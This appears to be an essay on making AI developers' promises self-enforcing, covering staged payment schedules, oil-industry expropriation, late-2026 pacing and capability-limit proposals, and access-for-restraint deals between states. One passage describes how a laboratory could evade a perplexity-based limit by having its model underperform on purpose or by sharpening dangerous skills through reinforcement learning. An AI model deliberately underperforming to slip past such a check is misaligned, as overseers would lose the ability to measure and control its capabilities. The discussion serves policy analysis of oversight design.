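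Suppose a four-year deal pays a developer $10 billion at the end of each year, and the developer could gain $25 billion by breaking the deal at any time. By the start of the third year it has only $20 billion left to lose, so it breaks the deal. If the deal instead pays the full $40 billion at the end of the fourth year, the developer has $40 billion to lose throughout.

Like the government in Thomas and Worrall's model, an AI developer will control the output, so the public should take its share early and the developer should get its reward late. The Windfall Clause does the opposite, as do the later contributions to Anthropic's fund, which depend on the share price reaching distant milestones. Ray also cites research on people who differ in patience, which found that efficient agreements reward the patient side later. A rich developer can probably wait longer than someone who has lost a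 job to AI, so this research also supports rewarding the developer later.

Those who promise the late reward may be tempted to break that promise. An employer could dismiss a worker just before the reward is due. Ray argues that the employer will hold back if other workers are watching or if replacements are expensive. Governments that promised a developer a generous final stage would face the same temptation, and their record is not encouraging. Thomas and Worrall note that Britain changed its basic tax on North Sea oil several times, raising it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

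### A schedule for the developer

Suppose the developer whose profits grow to $2 trillion gets there in four stages. At each stage, governments and suppliers provide something it needs, such as chips, electricity or a licence to sell, and they can refuse until it has paid. What they provide is worth $15 billion to the developer in the first stage, $45 billion in the second and $60 billion in the third, but only $30 billion in the fourth, because by then it has learned to manage without most of it. The developer has promised the public $120 billion in total. (The example leaves out discounting.)

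| Stage | Profits | All that others can still withhold | Still owed if everything is due at the end | Still owed under a staged plan | Staged payment due now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20bn | $150bn | $120bn | $120bn | $10bn |
| 2 | $60bn | $135bn | $120bn | $110bn | $35bn |
| 3 | $200bn | $90bn | $120bn | $75bn | $50bn |
| 4 | $2tn | $30bn | $120bn | $25bn | $25bn |

With a single payment at the end, the developer accepts three stages of supplies and then owes $120 billion with only $30 billion to lose, so the public gets $30 billion at most. Under the staged plan, the developer always has more to lose than it owes, so it pays the full $120 billion. The staged plan also does better if the forecast is wrong and the developer stops needing anyone after the second stage. The public would keep the $45 billion it had already received, whereas a single payment would have left it with nothing.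 This assumes the developer cannot take the money back, so the payments would have to go to an independent trustee.

The plan asks for half of the developer's profits in the first stage and 58% in the second, but only 1.25% in the last. A rival that had promised nothing could use the profits it kept to overtake the developer. Politicians would also have to defend a rate that falls as the developer gets richer. The public receives the full $120 billion it was promised, but that is only about 5% of the profits over the four stages. Making the early payments in shares would reduce the risk from rivals, because shares use no cash, and would give the public a claim that grows with the windfall.

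It is also hard to think of a reward that outsiders could still withhold in the final stage. Money would mean little to a developer with $2 trillion of profits. The developer might put more value on land and electricity for new data centres, a binding settlement of its future taxes, or permission to use its models in hospitals, courts and armed forces. But a promise not to tax or nationalise the developer is worth something only if the government could otherwise do so.

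For this reason, foreign investors tried to hold back part of their investment. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies built their plants in steps, even though this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when a government pressed for better terms. After a change in Canadian energy policy, Imperial Oil resumed a large oil project in six stages. Chip suppliers could similarly deliver one year's supply at a time and refuse to let a developer stockpile chips.

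Enforcers also need to keep some of their penalties in reserve. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalised the local petrol distribution businesses of several American oil companies. The United States suspended its aid the next year, as a recent law required. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the remaining petroleum marketing businesses, because it had already lost the aid.

### The last stage and the right to renegotiate

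The schedule works only if the developer pays before it receives anything. Suppose suppliers deliver first. Once the developer has its $30 billion of supplies in the fourth stage, it has no further deliveries to lose, so it keeps the $25 billion it owes. Suppliers who foresee this deliver nothing in the fourth stage. That makes the third delivery the last, so suppliers withhold it too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage until they deliver nothing at all. Thomas and Worrall argue similarly that if everyone knows which year is the last, the government will seize that year's output, and the company will not invest.

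If the developer pays first, the other side has the last chance to cheat. For example, a government could take the final $25 billion and still refuse the licence. Ray's model avoids this by assuming that one side must keep its commitments for the current stage. A chip supplier with a contract and a functioning court is roughly in that position, but a government that can change its own laws is not.

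People can know when the last stage will come even if the contract gives no date. If everyone knows that the developer's own chip factories will open in 2031, they know when it will stop needing outside suppliers. Uncertainty about that date would help keep the developer paying, because it could never be sure that a payment would bring nothing in return.

The two sides might also agree to drop the company's threat never to invest again, just as a lender and a defaulter might agree to drop a lending ban. Thomas and Worrall therefore also consider a milder punishment that the two sides would have no shared reason to cancel. In a simple version of the model, full investment under this punishment requires the government to give next year a weight of at least 0.71, compared with 0.5 under the harsher threat.

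Renegotiation is worse for the public when the developer has become stronger. Suppose the developer reaches the third stage owing $75 billion, but has found new suppliers, so outsiders can withhold only $40 billion. It can then offer $40 billion or nothing. Ray found that late rewards disappear if the two sides bargain afresh in every period, because the stronger side takes back what it had promised. If the developer keeps growing, the public would also enter each new round of bargaining in a weaker position.

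The Antarctic Treaty shows one way to allow a review without reopening everything. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, banning military activity in Antarctica and setting aside disputes over territory. It came into force in 1961, and after thirty years any country with decision-making rights could call a conference to review it, but none did. In 1991 the parties added a protocol that bans mining, with a similar right of review from 2048.

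The Antarctic mining ban continues after 2048 unless the parties agree to change it, although people often describe that as the year it expires. Lifting it would require binding rules on mining and the approval of all 26 countries that had decision-making rights in 1991. A country that becomes much more powerful before 2048 will not gain any votes. But if a conference adopted an amendment that did not come into force within three years, any party could withdraw with two years' notice.

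A developer's promise could likewise keep existing payments in place unless the recipients' trustee agreed to a change. A developer that simply demanded a better deal would then be in open breach. But no one has tested the Antarctic mining ban because mining there is not yet profitable enough, whereas a developer would want its review when the promise had become most expensive.

### Bargains that broke in booms

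Oil companies have seen promises become expensive to keep in a boom. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company gets good terms while a government needs its money and expertise. Once the company has drilled the wells, it cannot take them away, and the government demands a larger share. Thomas and Worrall found that terms should drift towards the government even if the company makes a new investment every year and has no wells to lose.

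Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 poorer countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership, according to figures that Thomas and Worrall cite. These firms made up about 4.4% of the book value of all foreign-owned firms in those countries. Most foreign investors therefore kept their property, though some may have accepted worse terms to do so.

Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin tested whether high oil prices lead governments to break these bargains. Their study, described in a VoxEU column, covered 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil companies between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs. Nationalisations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and returned when prices recovered. They were more likely when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when a country had a weak democracy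 or few constraints on its leaders. These patterns also held within individual countries over time, so they do not merely reflect lasting differences between countries. A later version, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, extended the period to 2006 and reached the same conclusions.

The column reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The role of prices also calls for caution because every country faces the same world oil price, so the 1970s amount to one or two booms rather than dozens of separate tests. Governments may also have copied each other. Mahdavi (2014) argues that a government has much less to lose by nationalising once others have done it. The wave had lasting effects, since national oil companies now control about 90% of oil and gas reserves, according to the Texas National Security Review.

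Governments seized oil companies even though they could have agreed in advance on a tax that rose with the oil price, which would have given them more money in a boom and left the companies a reason to keep investing. Guriev and his co-authors explain that the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so the company cannot rely on it to stop at the agreed rate. In their model, a government seizes the company when the immediate gain is large compared with what the company would bring in later.

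Governments did not always admit they were breaking a deal. In 2006 a Russian environmental agency threatened the licence for Shell's Sakhalin-2 oil field, and Shell then had to sell a majority stake to state-controlled Gazprom. Kazakhstan also cited environmental violations when it suspended work on a large field in 2007. An AI developer might likewise find a technical reason to suspend a payment.

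The comparison suggests that a share of profits is badly timed. In Thomas and Worrall's contract, a good year makes the government more tempted to break the deal, so the company promises it more in future. A Windfall Clause instead requires the developer to pay more in a good year. The oil study also gives some support for strong boards and independent trustees, if they can constrain a chief executive as political institutions constrain a president.

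In some ways, though, the developer resembles the oil company. It may spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that it can't move abroad, and a government could wait until they were built and then demand a larger share. But the developer can copy its models abroad, and oil companies had nothing comparable. The host country can also come to depend on the company. Thomas and Worrall mention research on the Mexican car industry, where local businesses came to rely on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them.

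### The pacing proposals of late 2026

Developers could also make safety promises in stages. Before moving to each new level of capability, a developer would have to provide evidence that its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders would check that evidence. In late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed something like this.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside testers and the embedded evaluators would check developers, and the government could block risky training.

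An earlier Anthropic framework, published in June, gave more detail on who would check developers. According to The Decoder, it would require them to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. False statements would bring civil penalties.

Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if Anthropic stopped believing safe AI was possible, "we would stop". That is weaker than the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, because it applies only if the company changes its own mind.

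*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and has delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggests the law should require. The difference gives a rough idea of what the company will do if its rivals don't join it. A developer that is 60 days ahead would still be 46 days ahead after a 14-day wait, but would be 30 days behind after a 90-day wait that its rivals did not share.

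A short wait may also end before anyone learns much. If evaluators need 45 days to test a model, a 14-day wait will end a month before they report. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

The OpenAI proposal would limit how capable models become rather than how quickly one follows another. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want laboratories to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But laboratories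 would adopt the limits jointly, so the proposal does not commit OpenAI to stop at a limit that its rivals ignore.

Laboratories would need a common measure to know when they had reached a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, describes the idea). If a model gives the pieces that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

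exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

Perplexity looks like a weak measure for a promise that a laboratory will be strongly tempted to break. The laboratory could train a model to predict text slightly worse than it is able to. It could also stay within the limit and use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error, to make the model much better at writing software or planning attacks with little change in its perplexity.

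| | Anthropic's own steps | Amodei's proposed law | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check or a wait | A new frontier model | A much stronger model | Reaching an agreed level of capability |
| Who verifies | Anthropic, with embedded evaluators | Outside testers, embedded evaluators and the government | Someone the laboratories would have to agree on |
| If a developer fails | Anthropic decides | The government can block training | It may not pass the limit |
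| Would it bind one firm alone? | Yes, for 14 days | No, it would bind all developers covered by the law | No, it depends on an agreement |

Others have asked for more independent arrangements. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A common limit on pace tends to preserve the companies' ranking, so the leader has less to lose from it than anyone else. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, although it does not make the proposal wrong, and a leader's support may be necessary.

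The checks may be the hardest part to supply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a regulatory framework OpenAI published in the middle of that year gave far more detail on pre-empting other laws than on the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess developers. A developer could agree to such a framework while giving up little, because nobody could yet show that it had crossed a threshold.

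Even a well-designed limit has to satisfy the staging rule. Suppose a 60-day wait costs a developer $5 billion today but will cost it $50 billion three models from now, when each model contributes far more to the next. A $30 billion penalty would be enough to deter the developer from skipping the wait today, but not three models from now. Smaller steps between limits would help, because a developer would gain less by skipping any one of them. A government that could physically stop a training run would also help, provided it learned of the run in time.

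### Trading access for restraint between states

States could also exchange benefits for restraint in stages. GovAI suggests making access to AI's benefits conditional on following safety protocols. The United States might, for example, give another country supervised use of its best models if that country agreed not to build its own. The arrangement could start with an older model and a short freeze on development, and expand each year if both sides complied.

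The United States could take back its concession more easily than the other country could. It could cut off access to a model on its own servers in minutes, while the other country could not recover the years of progress it had given up. If the American lead kept growing, the United States would become the side tempted to break the agreement. The other country would therefore want its benefits early and in a form it could keep, such as money, power stations or computing hardware on its own territory.

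A country that halts its AI programme should also make that concession easy to reverse. If it keeps the staff and equipment together, it might be able to restart within six months. If it dismantles the programme, restarting might take five years, and the threat to restart would give it very little leverage. The United States would prefer the opposite on both points, because a country that keeps its laboratories can also cheat more quickly.

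Benefits that nobody can withdraw may themselves be dangerous. A country that keeps computing hardware could later use it to train the models it had promised not to build, and a country that has model weights can copy them as often as it likes. GovAI warns that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities. Benefits that the provider can withdraw avoid much of this danger, but GovAI also notes that powerful states could use them to coerce weaker ones. For example, a country whose hospitals relied on American models might have to accept new demands unrelated to safety.

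Paying countries for restraint may also encourage them to start programmes that they can then offer to stop. A fixed payment for every country that joined would reduce this incentive, but it would probably be too low for China, which has the most to give up. To persuade China, the United States might have to share some control over its most advanced systems. China would then have something to withhold in later stages, but the United States would have to grant that control while it was still unsure of winning.
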